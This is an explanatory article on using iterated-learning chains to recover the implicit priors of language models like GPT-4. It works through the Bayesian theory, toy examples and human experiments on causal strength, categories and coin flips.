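# Eliciting the implicit priors of language models through iterated learning chains

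## What an implicit prior is, and why one would chain a model's answers to find it

Iterated learning is a method from cognitive science for recovering what a person or language model assumes before seeing the evidence in a question. The experimenter asks a question, uses the answer to generate the evidence for the next question, and repeats this until the distribution of answers stops changing. Under certain conditions, that final distribution describes those assumptions.

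Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. One set of chains concerns how long men live. Each prompt gives the current age of a random man and asks for a single number, the age he might reach. In Zhu and Griffiths' illustration, the first man is 20 and the model predicts 65. A computer then picks a random whole number between 1 and 65 and gets 51, so the next prompt is about a 51-year-old. The model predicts 78. A draw between 1 and 78 gives 32, the model predicts 89, and a draw between 1 and 89 gives 11. Each prompt contains only the latest age, not the earlier questions or answers. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each and used the 100 final predictions to estimate GPT-4's implicit prior over male lifespans.

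The vocabulary for this comes from Bayesian statistics. A hypothesis is a possible answer, here "this man will live to 78". The data are the evidence in the prompt, here his current age. The prior is the probability distribution over lifespans that the model brings to the question before it sees any age. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true: if a man lives to 78 and someone runs into him at a random point in his life, each age from 1 to 78 has probability 1/78, and 79 has probability zero. (This is why the computer draws the new age uniformly from below the last prediction.) The posterior is the distribution over lifespans after the age is known. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

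p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h), where h is the hypothesis and d the data.

As a toy example, suppose an agent believes that men live to exactly 60, 80 or 90, with the probabilities in the second column.

| Lifespan | Prior | Posterior if the man is 20 | Posterior if the man is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Hearing that the man is 20 barely changes the agent's beliefs about how long he will live, though it slightly favours short lives because any one year is a larger share of a short life. If the man is 70, the agent can rule out a lifespan of 60. An observer who sees only the reply "80" about a 70-year-old can't tell how much of it came from the age and how much from the agent's beliefs about men in general, and chaining is meant to separate the two.

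How the agent turns a posterior into a reply also matters. It might always name the most probable lifespan, which is 80 in both cases. Or it might draw at random from the posterior, saying 80 about the 70-year-old 77% of the time and 90 the rest. The theory behind the chain requires the random draw. In a language model, the sampling temperature seems to offer a way to get one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a number), and the temperature controls how the software picks among them. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token every time. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths therefore set it to 1, although a model that puts nearly all its probability on one number will still repeat that number.

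Each prediction in the lifespan chain depends only on the one before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain. Many Markov chains have a stationary distribution, a distribution over states that another step leaves unchanged. Once the chains reach it, individual answers still change, but the shares of 60s, 80s and 90s across many chains hold steady. If the toy agent samples from its posterior in every round, the stationary distribution is its prior, so the shares end up at 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 whichever of the three lifespans the chains started from.

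The last term is in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Zhu and Griffiths call their procedure iterated in-context learning to distinguish it from earlier machine-learning work that iterated the training itself, with each new network learning from the previous one's output. This repeated training can make models forget rare events, a failure called model collapse. A chain of prompts can't cause model collapse because the model's weights stay the same in every round.

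### Three meanings of "the model's prior"

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A model's implicit prior is the distribution of answers it gives when the prompt contains no evidence. For the lifespan prompt, one could measure it by deleting the age, asking the question a thousand times and counting the replies. Gupta, Corona and colleagues use "prior" in roughly this sense in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, where they report that models often show biased priors about a coin before the prompt includes any flips.

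Another is the distribution that best explains how the model responds to evidence. For example, one could ask the model about a 20-year-old, a 51-year-old and an 85-year-old, then look for the single distribution over lifespans that reproduces all its answers under Bayes' rule. Griffiths's *Connecting human and machine learning via probabilistic models of cognition* describes the simplest way to do this with people, which is to write down several models that assume different priors and see which fits the responses best. This method can only choose among the priors someone has thought to include, so if the true prior has an odd shape that isn't among them, the method will select a wrong prior that happens to fit best.

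The phrase can also mean the frequencies in the model's training text, which help shape the model's expectations but can differ from them. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, give an example with human listeners. Someone hears "I bought a bear/pear at the farmers' market", and the sound fits "bear" slightly better (likelihood 1 against 0.8). "Bear" is also the more common word in many collections of text, so a listener who relied on word counts would choose it. But a listener who knows what markets sell gives "pear" a prior of 0.9 in this sentence and ends up 88% sure of it. Meylan and colleagues conclude that no natural collection of text should be expected to match what people expect to hear. Language models' expectations can also differ from text frequencies because developers usually train the models further after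 they have learned from raw text. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, note that reinforcement learning at that stage can distort a model's probabilities.

The chain method is meant to recover the prior distribution that explains a model's responses to evidence. Every prompt in the chain contains some evidence, and the experimenter doesn't have to list candidate priors in advance. The result summarises behaviour, in that GPT-4 answers as if it held this distribution, whether or not the network stores a table of lifespans.

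For an ideal Bayesian, answers given without evidence would reflect the same prior as answers given with it, because with no data the posterior is the prior. Whether this holds for a language model has to be tested, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. A blog post, *Eliciting priors from LLMs by Gibbs Sampling* (2024), repeated one of Zhu and Griffiths' other tasks, in which the model is told how many minutes a cake has been in the oven and predicts the total baking time. With GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, 100 chains of 12 rounds gave answers that clustered at 30, 45 and 60 minutes. The post then removed the elapsed time from the prompt, kept the rest nearly the same, and asked 100 times. The distribution was quite different, and asking 1,200 times, to match the number of calls in the chains, didn't change it.

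This evidence comes from one task, one model and a comparison of histograms by eye, and 14 of the 100 chains broke because the model failed to return a whole number. Still, it's enough to show that we can't assume the two quantities are interchangeable. It doesn't settle which one should be called the "prior", because that depends on which one helps to predict the model's other answers.

### What goes wrong when one simply asks

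Asking outright is much cheaper than running a hundred chains, so the case for chaining rests on direct prompting having real defects.

The most obvious problem with asking a model directly is refusal. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 when superhuman AI, zero carbon emissions and a Mars colony would arrive, most replies opened with an apology for being unable to predict such things, and the informative ones gave ranges as wide as 2040 to 2100. In the chain, they instead asked conditional questions, such as when AI might surpass people in all areas if it reaches human level by a given year, and GPT-4 would name a year. However, the chained prompt also included an instruction to give a single year and nothing else, which may account for some of the difference.

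Stock answers are a subtler problem. Asked how long men live, a model may give the textbook life expectancy every time. This reveals nothing about the spread around that average, even if the model would make sensible, varied predictions about men of 30, 60 and 90. Asking for a random draw instead of an estimate may not help, because models are poor at that too. Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for random whole numbers from 0 to 99, one per prompt, and the results were far from uniform. When they had the model repeatedly redraw some of a set of 16 numbers given the others, the results came much closer to uniform. Their working hypothesis is that a model's conditional answers (this variable, given those) reflect its knowledge more faithfully than any single pass of generation. This is also the best general argument for chaining, but the experiment supports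 it only in part. In the version of Llama tuned to follow instructions, bias in the single draws carried over into the repeated redrawing. The correct distribution was also known in advance, so the experiment tested the model's ability to produce a stated distribution, which is not quite the same as exposing an unstated belief.

People and models also tend to round to numbers that end in 0 or 5, so a tally of direct answers will show spikes that have more to do with rounding than with cakes or lifespans. Chaining doesn't obviously fix this. In the one full chain that the blog post prints for the cake task, every number is a multiple of five: 80, 75, 60, 45, 30, 40, 30, 30, 45, 60, 30, 45. The evidence varies from round to round, but the model still rounds its answers, so the stationary distribution reflects that habit as well as the model's prior about cakes.

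### From a memory experiment to GPT-4

Psychologists used such chains before anyone interpreted them in Bayesian terms. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which a participant studied a story or picture and reproduced it from memory, and the next participant studied the reproduction. This method is called serial reproduction, and it works like the game of telephone. According to the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, Bartlett wanted to know how material changes through what people leave out and what they add.

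Around 2000 the linguist Simon Kirby arrived at the same structure while studying the origin of grammar. In his computer simulations, a learner observes some utterances, forms a hypothesis about the language behind them, and produces new utterances for the next learner. Over the generations the simulated languages developed compositionality, in which the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts, although Kirby had not built it in. His model gave iterated learning its name. Its learners form a general hypothesis about where the data came from, whereas the people in Bartlett's chains remembered one particular item.

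Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish then showed, in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, that if every learner in such a chain is Bayesian, the chain converges to the prior they share. They developed the analysis at length in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). They wanted to explain why languages look the way they do, but if chains converge to the prior, an experimenter can also run one to find a prior that isn't known. Psychologists first tried this on problems where they already had a good idea of people's biases, such as guessing a curve from a few points, and the chains ended roughly where those biases predicted. According to the OECS entry, however, iterated learning generally converges to outcomes that reflect the learners' biases, and matches the prior exactly only in some restricted cases.

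Researchers used serial reproduction on people for years before applying it to language models. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) applied it to BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They hid one randomly chosen word of a sentence, let BERT replace it, and repeated this for thousands of rounds. They use "prior" to mean a distribution over all possible sentences, so their chain has no separate question that presents evidence. Two years later, Zhu and Griffiths returned to the older format of hypothesis and data in their work on GPT-4, which let them give the model the same tasks that people had done.

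Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, have since applied the method to newer systems, running chains on 20 models to find each model's prior over how much of an investment a stranger will pay back. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, raise the serious objection that a responder with no prior, one that merely repeats the proportion of heads it has just seen, will also drive a coin-flipping chain to a tidy final distribution.

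A chain can settle down without having found a prior, so the resulting distribution needs further checks. It should stay stable when the experimenter rewords the prompt or starts the chain elsewhere. If it shifts, it reflects the procedure at least as much as the model. It should also agree with other ways of measuring the same assumptions, such as asking direct questions or fitting candidate priors, unless there is a good explanation for the difference. The most demanding test is whether the distribution helps predict the model's behavior on new questions, such as whether a lifespan distribution from a chain helps forecast answers to lifespan questions that were never part of it.

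## Why a chain of Bayesian learners settles on their prior

Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of Bayesian learners who share a prior and sample from their posteriors converges to that prior, whatever data the first learner saw. The proof requires only Bayes' rule and keeping the learner's probabilities separate from the procedure's.

### The proof

Let h be the hypothesis in one round and h′ the hypothesis in the next. The old hypothesis influences the new one only through the data d that pass between them. So to find the probability of moving from h to h′, we take every possible d, multiply the probability that h generates it by the probability that a learner who sees it answers h′, and add up the results:

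T(h → h′) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) × p(d | h)

The symbol Σ_d means "add up over all d", which in the lifespan chain means over all ages.

Now suppose the old hypothesis is itself a random draw from the prior. The probability that the next one is h′ is then

Σ_h T(h → h′) × p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) × p(d), where p(d) = Σ_h p(d | h) × p(h).

Here p(d) is the overall probability of the data, averaged over hypotheses in proportion to the prior. It's also the denominator that turns Bayes' rule from a proportion into an equation: p(h′ | d) = p(d | h′) × p(h′) / p(d). If we substitute this for the posterior, p(d) cancels:

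Σ_d p(d | h′) × p(h′) = p(h′)

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data under h′ add up to 1. If the hypotheses follow the prior before a round, they still follow it afterward, so the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain.

The two p(d) terms cancel only if the learner is right about how the procedure generates data. The p(d) in the denominator is the probability the learner assigns to the data when computing a posterior, while the other p(d) is how often the data actually turn up in the experiment.

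The same result follows without algebra. Suppose we draw a lifespan h from the prior, then draw an age d below it from p(d | h). This pair is a random draw from the joint distribution, p(h, d) = p(d | h) × p(h). We then keep the age but replace the lifespan with a draw from the posterior for that age. The posterior is the distribution of lifespans among all pairs with that age, so the new pair is also a random draw from the joint distribution, and the new lifespan is also a random draw from the prior.

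Statisticians call this erasing and refilling Gibbs sampling. They use it to draw from a known joint distribution that is too complicated to sample directly, by redrawing one variable at a time given the others. Griffiths and Kalish pointed out that iterated learning is a Gibbs sampler with two variables, the hypothesis and the data. The experimenter, however, knows only the rule for generating data, so she gets the hypotheses from the learner's answers and works out the learner's prior from the samples.

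### Three lifespans, worked through

A new toy agent believes that men live to exactly 60, 80 or 100, with prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The computer draws each man's age uniformly from 1 up to his lifespan. For any age up to 60, the likelihoods of the three lifespans are 1/60, 1/80 and 1/100. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.00417, 0.00625 and 0.0025, and dividing each by their sum gives a posterior of about 0.32, 0.48 and 0.19. The posterior is the same whether the man is 5 or 55, since both ages are possible under all three lifespans. An age above 60 rules out the lifespan of 60, and an age above 80 also rules out 80.

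| Age in the question | Posterior for 60 | Posterior for 80 | Posterior for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 61 to 80 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 81 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the current answers of 1,000 chains match the prior, 250 chains are at 60, 500 at 80 and 250 at 100. On average, the computer's draws sort them as follows.

| Current answer | Chains | Age 1 to 60 | Age 61 to 80 | Age 81 to 100 |
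|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 500 | 375 | 125 | 0 |
| 100 | 250 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 775 | 175 | 50 |

The agent now samples a lifespan from its posterior in each chain. Of the 775 chains with an age up to 60, it answers 60 in 250, 80 in 375 and 100 in 150. Of the 175 with an age from 61 to 80, it answers 80 in 125 and 100 in 50. It answers 100 in the remaining 50. The totals are again 250 chains at 60, 500 at 80 and 250 at 100. The counts also match within each age band, because the posterior for a band is the mix of lifespans that produced it.

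Only about a third of the chains at 60 stay there in the next round, but on average 121 chains move from 60 to 80 and another 121 move from 80 to 60, so the moves balance.

If all 1,000 chains start at 100 instead, the shares of 60, 80 and 100 after one round are 0.19, 0.43 and 0.37. After two rounds they are 0.24, 0.49 and 0.27, and after three they are within half a percentage point of the prior. Each round cuts the excess of 100s over the prior to about a sixth of its previous size. Griffiths and Kalish explain informally that the starting point is a single piece of information that reaches later learners only through their predecessors, while every learner applies the prior again.

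### The data settle somewhere else

The ages in the questions also form a Markov chain, and their distribution settles on p(d), the prior predictive distribution. This is the distribution of data produced by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then generating data from that hypothesis. For the toy agent, 77.5% of ages end up between 1 and 60, 17.5% between 61 and 80, and 5% above that. The average age is about 40, while the average lifespan under the prior is 80, so anyone who tallied the ages by mistake would underestimate the lifespan the agent expects for men by half.

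The result for data covers a slightly wider class of learners than the result for hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish show that it also holds for a learner who predicts new data by averaging over all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than choosing one.

In serial reproduction, the experimenter often sees only the data. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, analysed chains in which each person sees a fish and reproduces its width from memory, which becomes the width shown to the next person. The hypothesis is the fish's true width, which the participant infers but the experimenter doesn't observe. The participant passes on a reproduction that includes perceptual noise, so the chain settles on the prior predictive distribution.

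Xu and Griffiths assume that the prior and the noise are both Gaussian (bell-shaped). As a made-up example, suppose a participant expects fish to average 40 mm in width with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and perceives widths with an error whose standard deviation is 5 mm. The variances (squared standard deviations) are 100 and 25. Under Bayes' rule, the participant gives the observed width a weight of 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 and the expected width a weight of 0.2, so a 60 mm fish is reproduced as 56 mm on average. Uncertainty about the true width adds a variance of 0.8 × 25 = 20, and noise in the reproduction adds another 25. If the widths in one round have variance V, those in the next have variance 0.8² × V + 45. This variance settles at 125, the sum of the prior and noise variances, which matches their formula. The widths therefore end up centered on the prior mean of 40 mm, but with a standard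 deviation of 11.2 mm instead of 10.

Someone who knew the size of the noise could subtract it, but the spread would still be harder to trust than the mean because it depends on how participants remember and reproduce widths. Xu and Griffiths also considered participants who draw a width from the posterior but reproduce it perfectly. In the example, the widths of their fish would settle at a standard deviation of about 7.5 mm. If participants instead remembered their best guess and reproduced it with noise, the standard deviation would be 8.3 mm. The mean is 40 mm in all these cases, so it matches what participants expect on average under several accounts of memory, but only one of those accounts gives a spread equal to the prior plus noise.

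The lifespan chain avoids this difficulty, because the experimenter sees the hypotheses as well as the data.

### How fast a chain forgets its start

Three rounds were enough for the toy agent, but other learners need hundreds, and a coin example shows why. Suppose the hypothesis is a coin's probability of heads and each learner sees N flips. The Beta distribution, with parameters a and b, is a convenient family of priors for this problem. Reali and Griffiths (2009) used it in *The evolution of frequency distributions* to study how learners make an irregular language regular, where "heads" might mean putting the verb after the subject. Beta(1,1) treats every probability as equally likely, Beta(5,5) favours values near 0.5, and Beta(0.1,0.1) favours values near 0 or 1.

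After k heads in N flips, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + N − k), with a mean of (a + k)/(a + b + N). It's as if the learner had seen a + b extra flips beforehand, a of them heads. If the previous estimate was θ, the next learner sees Nθ heads on average, so the next estimate averages

w × θ + (1 − w) × a/(a + b), where w = N/(N + a + b).

The fraction a/(a + b) is the prior mean, so each round multiplies the average distance from that mean by w. Once the chain has settled, w is also the correlation between one estimate and the next.

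The table shows what this does with 10 flips per round.

| Prior | w | Distance left after 12 rounds | Rounds until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5,5) | 0.50 | 0.02% | 7 |
| Beta(1,1) | 0.83 | 11% | 26 |
| Beta(0.1,0.1) | 0.98 | 79% | 233 |

A weak prior, one worth only a few flips of evidence, barely affects the answer in each round, so the chain takes a long time to settle on the prior. Twelve rounds, the length of Zhu and Griffiths' lifespan chains, would be plenty for Beta(5,5) but far too few for Beta(0.1,0.1). A few flips are enough to overturn a Beta(0.1,0.1) prior, but it is easy to mistake for a strong one because a learner who holds it expects coins to be almost completely one-sided.

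You can't tell from a single chain whether it has settled. *Model 16*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, prints the head counts from one simulated chain with a flat Beta(1,1) prior and 10 observations per round. The counts begin 8, 9, 5, 7, 3, 2, 7, 2, 5, 0 and still vary widely at round 20. This is expected because the prior predictive distribution for this learner gives every count from 0 to 10 the same probability. Only the distribution across many chains settles. You can also pool successive answers from one chain, but neighbouring answers resemble each other. With w at 0.83, about 11 successive estimates give the average as precisely as one independent draw.

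The experimenter can make the chain converge faster by showing less evidence. With a flat prior and one flip per round, w falls to 1/3. With no flips, w falls to zero and the chain becomes direct prompting.

The same pattern appears for measurements with Gaussian noise. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, derived a factor with the form of w, with the number of measurements in place of N and the ratio of noise variance to prior variance in place of a + b. They tested the prediction on 135 people. Participants learned how the length of a bar related to the height of a slider, and their responses became the training examples for the next person in their family. The first person in each family learned a falling line, although people tend to expect a rising one. All five families that passed on four examples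 switched to a rising line, after one to ten generations. When people saw 40 examples, only two families in five switched within 11 generations, both when all 40 were different and when four were repeated ten times.

This fits the theory, though there were only 15 families. The switches were also abrupt. One person would draw a falling line and a later one a rising line, whereas the Gaussian formula predicts a gradual drift. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people's prior over such curves has several separate peaks. A chain with such a prior can stay near one peak for a long time and then jump, so it is hard to tell from a short run whether it has converged.

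Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein (2014) give general bounds for richer hypotheses in *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor*. They model a language as either n yes-or-no settings or an ordering of n constraints, and find that the number of generations needed to converge grows in proportion to n log n. Twenty yes-or-no settings allow about a million languages, but n log n is only about 60 (using natural logarithms). The number of generations also depends on a constant that varies with the details, so 60 isn't a prediction of that number. But the bound does mean that a chain can lose the influence of its starting point without visiting every hypothesis. According to Rafferty and colleagues, convergence gets slower as the model of language becomes more realistic.

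### What the proof assumes

A chain of language-model answers must meet all five of the theorem's premises for the theorem to guarantee that the chain's final distribution is a prior.

1. The learner samples from its posterior. A learner who always gives its best guess sends the chain to a different distribution. Griffiths and Kalish defend the premise for people by pointing to probability matching, the well-documented tendency to choose options about as often as they are likely to be right.

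2. The learner's likelihood is the one that generates the data. In the lifespan chain, that means treating the man's age as a uniform draw from his lifespan. If the learner gives the data too much or too little weight, the p(d) terms in the proof no longer cancel, and the chain can settle somewhere other than the prior even though every learner samples.

3. The learner's answers fit one joint distribution. An agent that holds a single prior and applies Bayes' rule with a single likelihood meets this premise automatically, but with a language model we see only the answers to separate prompts. The toy agent's answers have a pattern one could check. It favours 80 over 100 by 2.5 to 1 for a man of 30, and by the same 2.5 to 1 for a man of 70, since neither age distinguishes between those lifespans any better than the other. A model that gave 2.5 to 1 at age 30 and even odds at age 70 would have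 no single prior that explains both answers under this likelihood.

4. The prior is the same at every step. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *When extremists win*, simulated chains in which half the learners strongly expected a grammatical rule to be rare, with a Beta(1,10) prior, and half weakly expected it to be common, with a Beta(2,1) prior. Each learner saw 10 sentences. The average expectation across the two groups was that 38% of sentences would follow the rule, but the chains settled at 27%. The weakly biased learners gave the incoming sentences a weight of 10/13 and the strongly biased ones only 10/21, so the stubborn group pulled the others towards its own view. A chain that runs the same model with the same prompt wording throughout avoids the most obvious form of this problem. A chain that mixes models, or switches to an updated version partway through, doesn't.

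5. The chain can reach every state and runs long enough. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with a chain that can hold only two languages. A learner sees a speaker's reaction to one object and guesses which language the speaker uses. Suppose the prior gives one language a probability of 0.6. If the languages agree about half of all objects and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, their formula implies that each round cuts the distance from the prior to 40% of what it was. If the languages agree about nothing and speakers make one mistake in a thousand, it takes about 166 learners to halve the distance. With no agreement and no mistakes, the first learner's language lasts forever, and the final distribution depends entirely on where the chains began.

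The amount of evidence per round also matters for this last premise. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that if the amount of data each learner sees grows logarithmically with the round number, the starting hypothesis can survive indefinitely with high probability. Each round still leaves the prior unchanged, but the chain never converges to it. A coin chain whose prompts kept all the earlier flips would have a similar problem, because every later learner would still see the first batch, which is a good reason to include only the latest data in each prompt.

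Starting chains from different patterns helps show whether they have run long enough. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated learning*, ran 32 families of nine people on the bar-and-slider problem, with eight families starting from each of four patterns: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random points. By the end, 28 families were producing a rising line and four a falling one. Three of those four had started with a falling line and the other with random points. Nine generations were probably too few to remove the influence of the starting pattern in those families, so the final share of falling lines, one in eight, likely overestimates the prior probability people give them.

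## Three tasks given to people and to GPT-4

The convergence theorem assumes ideal Bayesian learners, and people may not learn that way. Psychologists therefore first tried chains on problems where they already knew people's biases.

### Chains on biases that psychologists already knew

The bar-and-slider experiment by Kalish and colleagues was one such test. Earlier studies had found that people's first guesses about how two quantities are related tend to follow a rising line, and that a rising line takes the least training to learn. In the chains, each of 288 students studied 50 pairs of bars, one horizontal and one vertical. They then produced the vertical bar for each of 50 horizontal bars, half of them new, without feedback. The students didn't know that anyone would learn from their answers.

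The most informative families are the eight that started from random pairs. Their first member had no pattern to learn, yet seven of the eight ended with a rising line. If iteration only added noise, the pairs would have stayed random. The most common shape across the families is the one people find easiest, but 32 families are too few to show how much probability people give to all the other shapes. Kalish and colleagues acknowledge that mapping the final distribution in more detail would take far more data.

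A finer test needs a problem with few enough hypotheses to count. In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) showed people drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. A "species" consisted of four of the eight possible amoebae, which gives 70 possible species of six types. A Type I species follows a rule about one feature, such as "large nucleus". Type II takes two features to describe, for instance "black and round, or white and square". Types III, IV and V are one-feature rules with an exception. In Type VI, no two members have more than one feature in common. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had found in 1961 that people learn Type I most easily, then Type II, then Types III to V, which are about equally hard, and then Type VI.

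On each trial, a participant saw two or three members of a species and picked the whole species from a display of every candidate that contained them (15 candidates after two examples, 5 after three). The computer then drew the next examples in that chain from the chosen species. Each person did six of these chains in parallel, one starting from each type, for ten rounds. They also did trials outside the chains, mixed in with the rest, where the computer picked the species.

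All species have four members, so any given examples are equally probable under every species that contains them. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to those species and rescaled to add up to 1. This lets researchers estimate the prior from people's individual choices without assuming that the chains converge to it.

| Type | Number of species | Estimated prior, two examples | Estimated prior, three examples | If all 70 species were equally likely |
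|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 0.687 | 0.651 | 0.086 |
| II | 6 | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| III | 24 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.343 |
| IV | 8 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.114 |
| V | 24 | 0.079 | 0.062 | 0.343 |
| VI | 2 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.029 |

Suppose the three examples all have large nuclei. Five species are still possible, and one of them is "large nucleus". Someone who holds the prior estimated from the three-example experiment and samples from the posterior would choose "large nucleus" 94% of the time.

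The chains moved towards the estimated prior from every starting type. Across rounds and types, the Bayesian model's predicted shares correlated with the observed shares at 0.997 with two examples and 0.992 with three. As the model predicted, the chains moved more slowly with three examples. Type I's share was still rising after ten rounds.

These correlations are a little less impressive than they look. Griffiths and colleagues fitted the prior to choices from inside the chains as well as outside them, so the model was partly predicting data it had been fitted to. They also excluded anyone who seemed to be answering at random, which removed 48 of 117 people from the first experiment and 9 of 73 from the second. But one prior still had to account for both single choices and how the shares changed over ten rounds from six different starting points. I think this is better evidence for the theory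 than the bar-and-slider result.

The priors estimated from the chains departed from the order of learning difficulty in one case. Type VI is the hardest to learn, yet a single Type VI species received about six times the prior probability of a single Type V species. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this is because Shepard's participants had to remember the members of a category, whereas here the whole species was on the screen, and Type VI species are strikingly symmetrical when laid out together. If so, the way an experimenter presents a problem can change the resulting prior.

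### The GPT-4 chains

Zhu and Griffiths picked three tasks that earlier researchers had given to people in chains: judging the strength of a cause, estimating a proportion and predicting everyday quantities. They used gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, whose training text ended in December 2023. Each task, like the lifespan one, had 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1. To get quick, intuitive replies, Zhu and Griffiths prompted GPT-4 to answer with only a single value.

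The table gives the starting points and the round by which Zhu and Griffiths judged each set of chains to have converged.

| Task | Starting point | New evidence in each round | Converged by round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of a cause that produces an effect | Both strengths 0.3 or 0.7 | Two samples of 16 cases | 7 |
| Strength of a cause that prevents an effect | Both strengths 0.3 or 0.7 | Two samples of 16 cases | 8 |
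| Coin flips | Probability of heads 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 10 flips | 1 |
| Male lifespan | 150 years | An age up to the last answer | 2 |
| Movie grosses | $3,000 million | Takings up to the last answer | 11 |
| Length of poems | 200 lines | A line number up to the last answer | 10 |
| Reigns of Pharaohs | 100 years | Years in power up to the last answer | 8 |
| Movie running times | 800 minutes | Minutes watched up to the last answer | 5 |
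| Cake baking times | 120 minutes | Minutes in the oven up to the last answer | 3 |

For the causal chains, at least, the judgment is based on a Mann-Whitney test, a standard check of whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another.

### Causal strength

Suppose a gene is active in 3 of 16 DNA fragments not exposed to a certain protein, and in 7 of 16 fragments exposed to it. Judging how strongly the protein activates the gene involves two unknowns. The background strength, w0, is the probability that something other than the protein activates the gene. The protein's strength, w1, is the probability that the protein activates a gene that would otherwise be inactive.

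If the two causes act independently, the gene stays inactive only when both fail:

p(active, with protein) = 1 − (1 − w0)(1 − w1)

Psychologists call this rule noisy-OR. Taken at face value, the counts above put w0 at 3/16, or 0.19, and w1 at 0.31. A protein can also suppress a gene. The gene is then active only if the background activates it and the protein fails to stop it:

p(active, with protein) = w0 × (1 − w1)

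This is the noisy-AND-NOT rule. With w0 at 0.3 and w1 at 0.7, about 79% of the exposed fragments would be active under noisy-OR and 9% under noisy-AND-NOT. In both versions, the rate without the protein is w0.

Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, gave this problem to 432 people. For half of them the protein activated genes, and for the other half it suppressed them. Participants saw the counts for 16 unexposed and 16 exposed fragments, then estimated how many fragments would be active in a new sample of 100 unexposed ones. They also estimated how many of 100 exposed fragments with initially inactive genes the protein would activate. In the suppressing version, this second estimate was how many of 100 initially active genes the protein would turn off. Dividing the answers by 100 gives w0 and w1, which a computer used to generate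 the next round's counts. Each participant did four chains of 12 rounds, one starting from each combination of 0.3 and 0.7 for w0 and w1.

In the last round of the chains, the protein's strength averaged about 80 out of 100 from every starting point, and strong proteins were common whether or not the background was also strong. Answers also clustered near 0 and 100, which Yeung and Griffiths connect to earlier findings that people tend to think of causes as deterministic, working always or never. Researchers had previously had to guess what prior people use here, and these results support neither of two of their proposals. One was that all strengths are equally likely. The other, the "sparse and strong" prior, says that people expect one cause to produce nearly all of the effect, so that a strong protein goes with a weak background or the reverse.

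The chains for the protein's strength converged by the third round, but those for the background strength hadn't converged by the twelfth. In the activating version, chains that began with a background strength of 30 out of 100 ended at an average of 40, and those that began at 70 ended at 59, so about half of the 40-point gap remained. The suppressing version gave nearly the same result. Yeung and Griffiths simulated learners with a flat prior and found that the background strength would take about 30 rounds on average to converge. With four chains per person, that comes to 120 trials, which they thought would bore and tire people too much.

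Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 the same story about genes and proteins, with 25 chains from each of the four starting points. The resulting distributions had the same overall structure as the human ones. This similarity is meaningful for the protein's strength, since neither set of chains still depended on where it began. It's harder to interpret for the background. GPT-4's chains passed the convergence test by round 7 or 8, but the human chains were still somewhat influenced by their starting points, so the two distributions could differ even if GPT-4 and people had the same prior. Zhu and Griffiths also repeated the task with four other cover stories and checked whether the recovered prior could account for further causal judgments by GPT-4, a more demanding test than resemblance to the human distributions.

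### Coin flips

The human study behind the second task best shows why a chain is useful. Reali and Griffiths first showed 30 students some unfamiliar objects, ten times each. Each object had two made-up names, which appeared in varying proportions. The students then named every object ten times, choosing between its two names. When the rarer name had appeared three times out of ten, they used it 3.6 times on average, and when it had appeared four times, they used it 4.7 times. Judging by these averages, people seem to reproduce the proportions they've seen, with no obvious bias towards using only one name for each object.

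Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task with ten families of five students, where each student's choices set the proportions for the next. By the fourth generation every object had a single name. The best-fitting prior was Beta(0.026, 0.026), which puts almost all of its probability near 0 and 1. This prior carries only about as much weight as a twentieth of an observation, so its effect became clear only after the answers had passed through a few people.

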